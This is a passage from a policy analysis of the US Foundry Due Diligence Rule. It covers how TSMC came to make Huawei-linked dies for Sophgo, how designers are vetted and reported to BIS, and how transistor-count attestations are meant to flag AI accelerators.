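The quantity was also informative. CSIS estimates that about 80 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so 2.9 million dies would need at least 36,000 wafers, and more to allow for defects. A Chinese company selling server or networking chips would need a remarkably successful product to use that many. The order was still small for TSMC, which shipped the equivalent of 12.9 million large wafers in 2024 alone. Its senior managers could easily have overlooked Sophgo, but the staff who handled the account had less excuse.

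It would be less fair to expect TSMC to have recognised Huawei's design. TSMC had made the original Ascend 910, and Tom's Hardware describes Sophgo's chip as closely resembling it, although the photographs show significant differences. To notice the resemblance, TSMC's engineers would have had to compare Sophgo's file with Huawei's old one. That would have meant using one designer's secrets to check on another, which designers fear a foundry might do.

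Heim's criticism avoids this difficulty because it requires TSMC only to have recognised what sort of chip it was making, not to have identified Huawei. He argued that TSMC should not have made the chip for any company headquartered in China, because the design was for AI and the risk of diversion to a company like Huawei was obvious. Heim was judging with hindsight, after others had taken the chip apart and identified it. Still, a Chinese designer's order for so many very large 7-nanometre dies looks like a red flag, even without seeing the finished accelerator.

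It is therefore plausible that Sophgo deceived TSMC about Huawei, but harder to believe that TSMC had no reason to ask about the chip. The most useful evidence would be TSMC's questions to Sophgo and Sophgo's answers, which neither company has published. If TSMC asked and Sophgo lied convincingly, TSMC did not ignore the risk, though it may still be liable under the product control. If TSMC never asked, its usual discretion towards customers helped Sophgo.

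US export rules already required TSMC to be more suspicious of Sophgo, a Chinese company, than of an American customer. The same order from a designer in California would have given TSMC little reason for suspicion. These rules conflict with a foundry's promise to serve everyone, which seems to call for asking Sophgo no more than it would ask an American customer.

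## Vetting customers and reporting them to the US government

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule makes this unequal suspicion part of the regulations, since a designer's standing with the US government determines how much a foundry must find out about it and whose statements the foundry may rely on. If the rule had applied in 2023, TSMC could not have relied on anything Sophgo told it about the chip's performance. It would have had to presume that the dies were controlled AI chips unless it packaged them itself or a packaging company trusted by the US government vouched for the finished product.

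### Approved, authorized and unlisted designers

The presumption covers every logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below. That includes phone processors and network chips as well as AI accelerators, so nearly every designer of advanced chips needs a way to overcome it.

An approved designer is one that the US government has vetted and listed by name. If the designer gives the foundry a datasheet showing that a chip's total performance and its performance relative to its area are below the limits in 3A090.a, the foundry can treat the chip as uncontrolled.

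An authorized designer can do the same without being on the list. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country from one of two groups, made up mostly of US allies and members of international export control agreements. Neither it nor its ultimate parent company may be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It must also agree to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry then reports to BIS.

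All other designers are unlisted, and the foundry may not rely on their own statements about a chip's performance. The foundry or an approved packaging company must instead attest to the number of transistors in the packaged product. If neither can, the foundry must treat the chip as a controlled AI chip and get a licence wherever the rules require one. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some unlisted designers, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based.

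| | Approved | Authorized | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose statement can clear the chip | The designer's | The designer's | The foundry's or an approved packaging company's |
| Who vets the designer | US government agencies | The foundry, using a BIS form | The foundry, under the general export rules |
| Quarterly report to BIS | No | Yes | No |

Approved or authorized status also matters to a designer whose chip is an AI accelerator, since an accurate datasheet could not show otherwise. For the most powerful chips, the 2025 rule limited a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing to products of approved and authorized designers. A licence exception lets exporters ship without applying each time. This one covers shipments to private companies outside the embargoed countries that will develop, produce or store such chips. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the exception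 when it rescinded most of the other rules from the same month.

### The first 33 names

BIS published the first list of approved designers with the rule. It has 33 companies, 26 of them American, counting BAE Systems, Inc., the US arm of a British defence group.

Many of the companies on the list are obvious choices. The list includes the chip companies AMD, Analog Devices, Broadcom, Cerebras, Intel, Marvell, Micron, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Texas Instruments and Western Digital, and four operators of very large data centres: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Apple, Cisco, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM and Tesla design chips mainly for their own products. BAE Systems, Boeing, Honeywell, L3Harris and Raytheon are from the defence and aerospace industries. Block is best known for payments. The seven companies based abroad are Infineon, MediaTek, Mitsubishi, Nokia, NXP, Realtek and Sony.

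No South Korean company is among the approved chip designers. Samsung is, however, on a separate list of 24 approved packaging companies, along with TSMC and Intel, so BIS trusts it to say what is in a packaged chip.

The agencies that chose the names considered each company's record of compliance with US export controls, any doubts about its ownership, and where it has its headquarters and main operations. They also considered its ability to prevent misuse or diversion of computing power, the volume and nature of its trade in chips, and whether it had a long history of buying advanced ones. The last two factors favour established companies, because even a trustworthy start-up is too new to have such a history.

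The 33 also got their status more easily than later applicants will. The rule that listed them also created the application procedure, so they did not have to go through it. A new applicant must describe its ownership and any business or corporate relationship with a government or military organisation. It must also list the advanced chips it expects to design, with their performance and intended uses, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS was much less specific about the original companies, promising "supplemental outreach" to check that they continue to comply.

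An approved designer therefore avoids having its foundry report on it. But a designer that applies to join the list has already told the government more than the foundry would have, because its list of expected chips reveals the company's product plans, while a design file shows only one chip.

The committee that decides on applications, which also manages the Entity List, considers similar factors, along with the export controls of the applicant's home country and the applicant's "relationships with U.S. and foreign companies". It cannot approve a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This restriction reflects a judgement about the governments of those places rather than the companies themselves. BIS explained that such companies may face heavy pressure to give foundries false information to get restricted chips made.

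A rejected applicant faces no new licence requirement and can apply again. BIS can also suspend or revoke an approval.

BIS does not appear to have published how many designers have applied or how many it has added. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740*, a copy of the list checked in June 2025, has the same names as the original from AMD through Nvidia. In its April 2026 paperwork estimates, BIS forecasts 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. Packaging companies file the same kind of request, so the difference between these numbers does not imply that BIS expects to reject most applicants.

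### The end of authorized status

Most designers do not need approval for now, because any company that meets the conditions can get authorized status. BIS noted in 2025 that the eligible countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most designers could continue without a licence.

Authorized designer status was meant to be temporary. After 13 April 2026, a designer would keep it only if it had applied for approval, and the status would end 180 days after it applied. Less than a week before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. BIS said this would give designers more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications.

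The 180 days run from the date of application, whether or not BIS has reached a decision. A designer that applies on 31 December 2026 keeps its status until 29 June 2027. One that applied on 1 July 2026 and is still waiting would lose its status as soon as the new terms begin, because its 180 days end on 28 December. Read literally, the rule gives prompt applicants less protection than late ones. BIS probably did not intend this, but a designer with wafers in production would want to know before the new year whether it will keep its status.

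Losing authorized status does not stop production. A Taiwanese company that designs modest phone chips could rely on its foundry or an approved packaging company to attest to the transistor count. Designers of larger chips may not have that option. Their ability to use a foundry without a licence will increasingly depend on whether, and how quickly, a committee in Washington approves them.

### The vetting form

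For each authorized designer, the foundry completes a "know your customer" form, similar to the checks a bank makes before opening an account. The form has 21 yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is always the worrying answer. The foundry must explain how it resolved each "yes", and if it cannot, the answer counts as a red flag.

The foundry uses seven questions to test whether the company is what it seems to be. It checks whether the designer has no website, whether the website's internet address points to a different region from its offices, whether the country code of its phone number matches its location, whether its email address lacks the company's domain name, and whether its physical address is invalid. It also checks whether a supposedly civilian company shares an address with a military facility, and whether public records contradict what the company says about its business, for instance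 by showing very few employees at a supposedly large firm.

Three more compare the designer with the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US lists of restricted parties. The foundry looks for the designer's name and address on the list, then checks whether the designer shares any senior managers or technical leaders with a listed organisation. Checking a name takes minutes, but finding out where else a company's lead engineers work is much harder, particularly if they have common names or the company does not publish a list of its staff.

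Another three concern ownership and the other companies in the transaction. The foundry must look for headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country among the designer's parent companies, subsidiaries and ultimate owners, and among the other parties to the transaction. It must also check the designer's corporate family against the screening list. The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires foreign foundries to look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in those places.

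The last eight questions are about the order itself. The foundry must say whether the stated use fits the designer's business and whether the quantity fits its size. It must note whether the final destination is a freight forwarder, a company that arranges shipping for others, and whether the deal involves several forwarders in third countries. It checks for invoices that name other parties and for payments from countries with no other connection to the deal. It must also say whether the designer has refused to answer questions about end users and uses, and whether the designer is paying more than the known market price.

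Refusing to name customers and overpaying are awkward warning signs for a foundry that has promised secrecy and service on commercial terms. A designer may refuse to name its customers to keep them confidential, and foundries have always respected that kind of caution. Overpaying is also hard to judge when TSMC's most advanced lines are full. A designer offering a high price for early delivery could be a front for someone who cannot buy openly, or a start-up afraid of missing its launch.

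The form would probably catch a careless front company. If Sophgo had ordered through a small firm in Taiwan, the questions about ownership and order size should have given TSMC reason to ask more questions. A careful organiser could still hire engineers with no listed employer, put the shares in someone else's name and build a plausible website. BIS acknowledges that the form's questions are not a complete check.

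### What reaches BIS

The foundry sends the completed form to BIS as part of a quarterly report on each authorized designer, so BIS sees the answers and the explanations for them.

| Information | In the quarterly report? |
|---|---|
| Designer's name, address and contact person | Yes |
| Answers to the 21 questions, with explanations | Yes |
| Product names, and model numbers if the foundry knows them | Yes |
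| Quantity sold to the designer during the quarter | Yes |
| Prices and the designer's own customers | Only if an explanation on the form mentions them |
| Orders for future quarters | No |
| The design file | No |

The first report was due on 31 May 2025. Under the 2025 timetable, quarters begin in February, May, August and November, and each report is due about a month after its quarter ends.

The designer's most valuable secret, the file, thus stays with the foundry, but the report still contains information that a rival would want. A foundry ships dies before they are assembled into servers or phones, so BIS could receive a product's name and quantity before the designer has announced it. The report would also show whether sales of an existing chip were rising or falling.

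It is less clear which chips the foundry must report. The duty applies to chips "specified" under 3A090.a and those "presumed to be specified", but part of the list of what a report must contain mentions only chips "classified" there. If a designer's datasheet has already overcome the presumption, the foundry could reasonably conclude that the chip no longer counts, and would then report little except AI accelerators. A cautious foundry might instead report every advanced logic chip it makes for an authorized designer, including chips for phones and cars. The foundry's choice makes a considerable difference to a designer that has never made anything for a data centre, because its chips might be reported only under the cautious approach.

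Approved designers are exempt, so Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom and most of the other companies that compete for TSMC's newest lines do not appear in these reports. The original list can cover only a small share of TSMC's customers, though probably a large share of its advanced business. The foundry still has a general duty to investigate red flags. BIS also says it watches licensing and trade data and could require reporting for an approved designer that caused concern.

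The reporting duty also excludes unlisted designers, because BIS controls their chips through the presumption. Each quarter, BIS therefore sees only the orders of companies that are from friendly countries but lack formal approval.

### Why BIS put the duty on foundries

BIS collects reports from foundries mainly because this gives it a view of the whole market through a handful of companies. Only a few foundries can make chips powerful enough to fall under 3A090.a, but they work with many more designers and packaging companies. BIS also considers foundries the best placed to provide information about possible diversion and to help verify what designers say.

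This is in some tension with BIS writing the rule on the grounds that foundries could not reliably tell what they were making, though the report mostly covers things a foundry does know, such as whom it dealt with and how many chips it sold them. Reports from the designer would be a less useful check, since a company that lies to its foundry would presumably lie to BIS too. If a designer's public sales later fell far short of the quantity in a foundry's report, BIS would have a reason to ask what happened to the other chips.

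Foundries and other companies had also asked for guidance on how to establish that a chip is below the limits, and BIS presents the rule as a response to those requests. After the Sophgo case, a foundry might well prefer filling out a form to having a general duty to be suspicious of its customers.

BIS expected the paperwork to take little time. It estimated that the 2025 rule would lead to 375 more licence applications a year, at about half an hour each. It also expected 1,704 other submissions, some to BIS and some between companies, taking 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. In April 2026, it estimated that 75 requests would take 38 hours, or about 30 minutes each.

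Those times seem plausible for entering and sending finished answers, but they cannot include much investigation. Tracing a designer's ultimate owners through several countries could take days, and listing future chips with their technical specifications would require work from the designer's engineers and lawyers.

The chip industry objected to the workload. In *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main US trade group, asked BIS to exempt small chips, foundries' own test chips and "multi-project wafers", on which several designers share the cost of making prototypes. A shared wafer may carry only a few hundred dies of each design, but the association said every submission brought a substantial regulatory burden. It also wanted wholly owned subsidiaries of approved US companies to share their parents' status.

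None of the association's objections to the foundry provisions concerned confidentiality. This is only weak evidence that designers do not see the reports as a serious threat. The association represents the US chip industry (more than 99% of it by revenue), and many of the largest American designers are on the approved list and exempt from the reports. A small Taiwanese or European designer has more to lose and less influence over what a US trade group writes.

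### The request that TSMC declined in part

The quarterly report covers the kind of information that TSMC withheld from the Commerce Department's voluntary questionnaire. The department published the questions on 24 September 2021, with answers due by 8 November. Besides inventories and deliveries, it asked chip manufacturers about their process nodes, their backlogs and how they allocated scarce supply. For each product, it asked for the top three customers and the percentage of sales to each.

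Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that the government had other ways to get the data if companies did not cooperate. Like TSMC, Samsung answered without giving customer details, according to South Korean press reports at the time.

The 2021 request covered the biggest customers as well as the small ones, and Apple's share of TSMC's output would have been among the most sensitive facts in the answers. The current report leaves out every approved designer, but it lists names, products and exact quantities for the rest every quarter, with no end date.

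The legal position has also changed since 2021, when TSMC could protect its customers by declining to answer some of the questions. A foundry that makes chips for authorized designers must now file the reports. The designers have agreed to this as a condition of their status, so TSMC can comply without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Any objection now has to come from a designer, which would lose its authorized status by objecting and might then need a licence to get its chip made.

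TSMC can therefore promise these customers less secrecy than before. It can still promise to keep their plans from rivals, but it can no longer say, as it did in 2021, that the US government receives no customer-specific information. More of the old promise still holds for designers on the approved list, at least as far as the foundry is concerned.

### Leaving the judgement to the government

Government lists could help a foundry remain neutral. Without them, TSMC has to decide for itself whether a customer is honest, and a designer it turns away may suspect that a larger customer objected or that TSMC is quietly siding with Washington. If TSMC refuses because the designer is on a published list, the designer knows that the government made the decision and can apply to have it changed.

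A common list also makes it harder for foundries to compete by vetting customers less carefully. Samsung and Intel must apply the same categories as TSMC, so a designer gains nothing by looking for a foundry that asks fewer questions. If an approved designer provides a false datasheet, the foundry can point out that the government had vetted the designer and that the rule allowed the foundry to rely on the designer's statements.

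This works best for the 33 companies that already caused the least worry. For authorized designers, the foundry still has to complete the form, judge whether an explanation is good enough and decide whether to continue. Two foundries could reach different conclusions about the same payment from a third country. The lists may even encourage foundries to refuse unlisted designers, because a foundry with full production lines has little reason to take on extra work for a small customer when an approved one is waiting.

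Such a refusal would be commercial, because the small customer costs more to serve. But the extra cost comes from the customer's legal status, which depends partly on its nationality and age. A foundry can apply the rule identically to everyone and still treat customers unequally, because the rule itself sorts them into unequal categories.

The US government does not judge impartially between states, and BIS does not claim that it does. The government's lists can protect a foundry from the charge of choosing its own favourites, but they do little to help it avoid taking sides between the United States and China, because the foundry is now sorting its customers according to US decisions.

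### A regulator with shares in a rival foundry

The reports raise another difficulty, because they go to a government that part-owns Intel, whose foundry business competes with TSMC and Samsung for outside customers. In August 2025 Intel agreed to sell the government 433.3 million shares, then a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid.

The Commerce Department, BIS's parent, is the government's party to the agreement. The department therefore receives reports about foreign foundries' customers and also holds Intel shares, whose value depends partly on whether Intel can attract such customers. The government also received a warrant, a right to buy another 5% of Intel at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. That condition discourages Intel from selling the foundry business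 and shows that the government wants the business to survive.

Intel described the government's stake as passive. The government has no board seat and no right to information from Intel, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. These terms limit the government's influence over Intel, but they do not address a TSMC customer's worry that the government might pass information to Intel.

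US law offers protection against that. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from publicly releasing the information it collects through export licensing and reporting, unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that doing so is in the national interest. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential business information without legal authority, for example by emailing a quarterly report to Intel's sales team, can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

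The protection is weaker against less direct uses. An official who has seen the reports could join discussions about which designers Intel should approach, without passing on a document or quoting a figure. The government could also use what it knows about demand for foreign foundries when it sets tariffs or negotiates with Taiwan. Those decisions might help Intel even if the government disclosed nothing to the company.

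The reports are also of limited value to Intel because its foundry business most needs very large customers, and companies such as Nvidia and Apple are exempt. For smaller designers, however, a report lists a contact person, the products and the quantity of each, which is close to what a salesperson would want before making a call. Many of these designers cannot easily get enough capacity at TSMC, so they might be willing to consider Intel.

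Approval gives the government a more direct form of influence. Its reviewers may consider an applicant's relationships with US companies, and the rule does not specify which relationships count or how much. A designer waiting for a decision could conclude that ordering from Intel would help its case. BIS has never said so, and the more natural reading is that reviewers are checking for suspicious partners, but the designer could not easily confirm that.

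There is no public evidence that BIS has shared a report with Intel or favoured Intel's customers. The US government wanted Intel to succeed long before it owned any shares, as the original grants show, but the stake gives the department that collects the data a financial interest in that success. A formal barrier between the officials who read the reports and those who manage the Intel investment would address much of the concern, but the Foundry Due Diligence Rule does not contain one.

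## Checking a chip for AI features without reading its design

If a designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs evidence from the chip itself, but its contract may forbid it to study the design. BIS addressed this by having foundries and packaging companies estimate the number of transistors in the finished product, which they can usually do from the size of each die and the process used to make it.

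### What a foundry can see

For any job, the foundry knows the node, the die size and the number of wafers. If it also does the packaging, it knows what else goes in the package. It also has the designer's layout file, usually in GDS format. Its computers already process this file to check that the shapes follow the process rules and to prepare the masks. These steps treat the design as geometry, so nobody at the foundry has to know whether a given block multiplies numbers or decodes video.

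The foundry does not normally receive the chip's architecture documents, the code that describes its circuits, or the software that will run on it. It also has only the designer's statement of what the chip will be used for.

Some physical features of an AI accelerator are visible without reading its design. AI calculations consist largely of multiplying numbers and adding up the results, so accelerators contain large grids of identical circuits for doing this, called arithmetic arrays. Many have interfaces for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) along their edges, with thousands of closely spaced contacts. Some have fast links to neighbouring dies, so that several dies can work as one processor. The dies also tend to be very large.

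Each of these signs has innocent explanations. Phone processors contain arithmetic arrays for handling photographs and speech, many server processors consist of several linked dies, and some processors for scientific supercomputers use HBM. A very large die with all the other features is much more suspicious, but someone has to examine the layout to find the arrays.

### What the law measures

None of these features is part of the legal definition of a controlled AI chip. Category 3A090.a covers a chip if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a "performance density" of at least 5.92. A chip below 4,800 is exempt if its designer neither designed nor marketed it for data centres.

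The formulas are:

- Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- Performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles the figure because datasheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the larger number going into the multiplication. A chip that supports several bit lengths gets the highest of their scores, and the calculation ignores the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. The applicable area includes all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind that modern processes use.

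Nvidia's A100, an accelerator that TSMC makes at 7 nanometres, meets both tests, for example. According to Nvidia's specifications, it can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the total processing performance is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The die measures 826 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 6.04.

The density test covers smaller chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance of exactly 1,600 needs more than 270 square millimetres of applicable die area to fall outside 3A090.a.

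### Why the layout does not give the answer

The A100 also shows why these numbers are hard to get from a layout. Nvidia's figure of 312 trillion comes from 108 processing blocks, each able to do 1,024 multiply-accumulate operations per tick of a clock that runs at up to 1.41 gigahertz. An engineer studying the layout could find the blocks and, with much more work, calculate what each can do in one tick. But they would find 128 blocks, because the design includes 20 that Nvidia does not use in the finished product. Spare blocks let a manufacturer sell dies with small defects.

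The layout also does not show the clock speed. If Nvidia had rated the same silicon at 1.35 gigahertz, about 4% slower, its total processing performance would have been about 4,780 and its performance density about 5.8. That would have moved the chip into 3A090.b, the category for somewhat less powerful data-centre chips.

Performance density is no easier to check, because the foundry knows the die's area but still needs its total processing performance. The exemption for chips not meant for data centres depends partly on how they are marketed, which the foundry cannot learn from the layout.

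BIS acknowledged this difficulty in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It also noted that contracts may bar foundries from analysing design files, though it did not say how common such contracts are. It concluded that the controls would work better with measures that companies could verify. The foundry can confirm the node immediately and can establish the transistor count by contacting the packaging company.

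### The presumption and the packaging attestations

The presumption that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, whatever its node, but it applies only to foundries and packaging companies. A designer that later resells the chip classifies it by its actual performance, so a chip treated as an AI accelerator when it leaves the factory can later be classified as an ordinary processor.

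To clear an unlisted designer's chip, an attestation must state that the finished package contains fewer transistors than a set limit. It must come from whichever company packages the chip, either the foundry or an approved packaging company. If the foundry does the packaging, it must do so outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

The limit depends on the date of export and on whether the package contains HBM:

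| Export completed in | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Unclear |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The higher limits presumably allow for ordinary chips gaining transistors as processes improve. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a limit of 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for exports from 2029 onward, but did not mention 2028. Read literally, the rule would raise the limit for chips without HBM to 35 billion, return it to 30 billion for a year and then raise it to 40 billion. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last for two years. When it amended the same note in April 2026, it only extended the deadline for authorized designers and did not fix the gap.

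The note's last paragraph contains a worse slip. Under it, foundries are to presume that a chip is controlled if the transistor count is "below 30 billion", which is the reverse of the rule's purpose. BIS's own explanation of the paragraph refers to counts exceeding the limit, so the intention is clear enough, but a compliance department would still have to infer it.

### Counting transistors

The rule counts transistors on every advanced logic die in the finished package, but not on memory chips or logic dies made with older processes. For each die included, the foundry or packaging company multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre.

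Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. A die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors, so it passes if it is the only advanced logic die in the package. If the packaging company puts two of these dies in one package, the count is 50 billion and the product fails, although the dies themselves are unchanged. This is why BIS wants the attestation from whoever does the packaging.

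A fixed transistor limit becomes stricter as processes improve. At 50 million transistors per square millimetre, a die can measure almost 600 square millimetres and still count as having fewer than 30 billion transistors. At 200 million per square millimetre, it has to be smaller than 150 square millimetres.

The density calculation usually overestimates the number of transistors, because no chip fills its whole area as tightly as the process allows. BIS acknowledges that the result may be "significantly higher" than the true count. For the A100, a density of 90 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the figure analysts give for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, would produce an estimate of 74 billion. Nvidia states that the chip has 54.2 billion. An overestimate does no harm if it is below the limit, because the true count must be lower.

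When the estimate is too close to the limit or slightly above it, the foundry can use standard design verification software to count the transistors in the layout file. This is more accurate, but the foundry has to process the file for a purpose other than manufacturing, which its contract may not allow. The designer can agree to the count, and would have good reason to if the alternative were a licence application.

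Ordinary phone processors pass easily. Apple says the A17 Pro, the 3-nanometre processor in the iPhone 15 Pro, has 19 billion transistors. The A100 fails by a wide margin with either method. Apple and Nvidia are both approved designers, so their foundries can rely on datasheets instead of counting transistors. An unlisted company with a similar phone processor would need the attestation.

### Errors in both directions

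A transistor count measures how much circuitry a chip has, but a designer can use that circuitry for many things besides AI. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, far more than the A100, but can do only a small fraction of the A100's AI arithmetic. If an unlisted designer ordered a chip like this, it would fail the transistor-count test, and the foundry would have to treat it as a data-centre accelerator. Large server processors and network switches could have the same problem.

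The method can also clear chips that the law covers. A chip with half of an A100's processing blocks on half the area would have about 27 billion transistors and a total processing performance of about 2,500, but its performance density would still be about 6.04. That meets the second test in 3A090.a, so the chip would be a controlled accelerator if its designer intended it for data centres. The density calculation would probably put its transistor count above 30 billion, but the foundry could then count from the layout and find that it was under the limit. The 30 billion limit applies whether or not the chip has HBM.

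The planned increases in the transistor limit will let through more chips that are controlled under 3A090.a. Nvidia's L4, a data-centre chip without HBM, has 35.8 billion transistors on a die of about 294 square millimetres. Its total processing performance is about 1,940 and its performance density about 6.6, so 3A090.a covers it. An equivalent chip from an unlisted designer would fail the transistor count in 2027 but pass from 2029, when the limit for chips without HBM rises to 40 billion.

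BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limits is an advanced AI chip. That is reasonable for the largest accelerators, which have far more than 30 billion transistors, but these examples show that it is too confident for everything in 3A090.a. A successful attestation removes the presumption without changing the chip's performance, so if the chip exceeds the legal thresholds, the foundry can still be liable for shipping it without a licence.

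Limiting both performance density and the estimated number of transistors makes one kind of evasion harder. A designer could lower a chip's performance density by making the die larger than necessary, but the extra area would also raise the transistor estimate, which could then exceed its own limit.

### The earlier limit of 50 billion

BIS had already tried a transistor count in October 2023. Under Red Flag 19, a foundry had to investigate when a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and HBM.

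BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the performance thresholds in 3A090. For those chips, the red flag gave foundries no help in checking what their customers told them. A foundry that did not package the chip might also not know whether HBM would be added.

The die that TSMC made for Sophgo may have been in this gap. If the transistors on its roughly 666 square millimetres were packed as tightly as those of the A100, another 7-nanometre chip, it had about 44 billion. That would have been too few to trigger the old red flag, at least for a single die, but well above the new limit of 30 billion. The estimate is rough because chips made with the same process can differ considerably in density. It suggests that TSMC could have followed the 2023 transistor test correctly and still made the die, although the order had other suspicious features.

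The 2025 rule also puts the burden of uncertainty on the foundry. Under the presumption, a foundry that does not know the number of transistors in the final product must treat the chip as a controlled accelerator, whereas under the red flag it might have had no reason to investigate.

### The industry's technical objections

In its March 2025 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted the rule's purpose but argued that the rule covered many harmless chips and that some of its checks could not work as written.

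The association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than ten billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. A single chip of that size is a poor accelerator, but six dies with nine billion transistors each would make a package of 54 billion. Apparently anticipating this, the association suggested that if BIS was worried about small chips, the exemption could exclude those with HBM or an equivalent capability, such as connections between dies. This narrower exemption is sensible, but the foundry would need to know whether a die had such connections, which is harder to check than its area.

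The association also wanted an exemption for multi-project wafers, which carry prototypes for several designers. A foundry typically ships the prototypes as bare dies or wafers, so no one can yet count the transistors in a finished package. The association argued that the number of transistors in each die is fixed by then, which reduces the risk that someone will package the dies into a more powerful chip. That argument is weak, because a packaging company can still combine several dies. The small quantities are a much better reason for an exemption. The association offered to accept a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per shared run for each end user, and Sophgo's order was thousands of times larger than that.

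The exemption it requested for foundries' own test chips is easier to justify. Even if an outside packaging company handles these chips, the foundry is both the designer and the final recipient, so no customer could be deceiving it.

More fundamentally, the association objected that the packaging company could not possibly give an accurate attestation at the time it was required. When the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs that attestation before it can send the wafers. The package doesn't exist yet, so the packaging company can only describe what it plans to make, and even for that it needs technical details from the foundry.

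This is the association's best point. BIS chose the transistor count so that foundries would not have to rely on the customer, but an attestation based on a packaging plan still depends on what the customer has said it wants. The association proposed letting foundries ship to approved packaging companies without an attestation. BIS would lose little by agreeing, because the presumption also applies to the packaging company, which would still have to count the transistors before sending the finished chips to anyone else. By then, the packaging company could count the actual dies.

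The association also said that only the company that packages a chip can confirm the count, but BIS allows companies that only test chips to apply for the approved list. The original list includes Ardentec, a Taiwanese company that specialises in testing.

Finally, the association asked BIS to leave dummy transistors out of the count. Designers add these transistors, which have no function in the circuit, so that etching, polishing and other manufacturing steps affect the whole chip evenly. BIS's instructions for counting from the layout mention "both active and passive" transistors but don't define passive ones, so a cautious foundry would probably include the dummies. A chip could then fail the count because of transistors that do no calculations.

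Excluding transistors that aren't connected to a functioning circuit would make the count fairer, but the foundry would need to know more about the design to identify them than to count every transistor. The choice makes no difference when the foundry uses the density calculation, which ignores what is on the die.

### What the method keeps secret

The density calculation hardly affects confidentiality, because it uses only the node and the die's area, which the foundry already knows. Anyone who later buys the product can also measure the die, as TechInsights did with Huawei's accelerator.

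An attestation from a packaging company reveals slightly more, because the package may include dies from another foundry, and their transistors count towards the total. If the packaging company gave the exact number, the first foundry could estimate how much advanced silicon the designer was buying elsewhere. The rule requires no more than a statement that the total is below the limit, which would reveal much less.

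Counting from the layout file is more sensitive, even though the result is a single number. The software does not need to identify what any part of the chip does, and no one at the foundry needs to look at the design. But the designer has to trust the foundry to run only that analysis, and cannot easily check that it does. A foundry could reassure its customers by asking permission each time and keeping only the result.

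A foundry that wanted to identify accelerators more reliably would have to look for arithmetic arrays and memory interfaces, then estimate how much computation each array could do. The designer would give up a lot of secrecy, because the foundry's engineers would learn how it arranges its chips and could not forget this when they next discussed a competitor's project. The result could still be wrong, because the engineers would not know the final clock speed or how many blocks the designer intended to switch off.

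Deeper inspection also creates a legal risk for the foundry, because BIS could later use anything an engineer noticed in a design as evidence of what the company knew. A transistor count is a defined task, and it leaves the foundry with a record that the check was done.

Testing finished chips is another way to check them without reading their designs. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires independent testing in the United States to verify the performance of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 that are exported to China. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the testing laboratory must meet conflict-of-interest requirements, and no company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control it. The laboratory can test a representative sample that it selects from each batch.

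A similar test could correct many of the errors in transistor counting. It would clear a large laptop processor and could catch a small accelerator, and the foundry would only need to learn whether the chip had passed. However, the laboratory would see the chip's performance before launch, and the designer would have to wait for the result. A dishonest designer could also supply software that slowed the chip during the test and later remove the restriction. Testing could not fully replace the transistor count because it requires a working chip, so the foundry must already have made at least a first batch.

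Counting is a reasonable compromise for most unlisted designers. It protects their designs much better than inspection would, and its mistakes mainly affect chips that are unusually large or close to the legal thresholds. It works less well against a designer who plans around the limits. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began relying less on counting for some of the designers it trusted least.

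## Excluding designers by headquarters instead of checking each chip

A foundry can try to keep AI accelerators out of Chinese hands by examining every chip and refusing only the accelerators, or by refusing all advanced chips from designers in certain countries, whatever the chips do. A transistor count is a crude test, but its result at least depends on the chip. The November 2026 rule lets foundries keep using the count for designers in much of the world, but not for those based in a long list of countries or owned by companies there. A foundry must presume that an advanced chip from one of these designers is an AI accelerator, even if it measures the chip and finds it far too small to be one.

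### Who can no longer use the count

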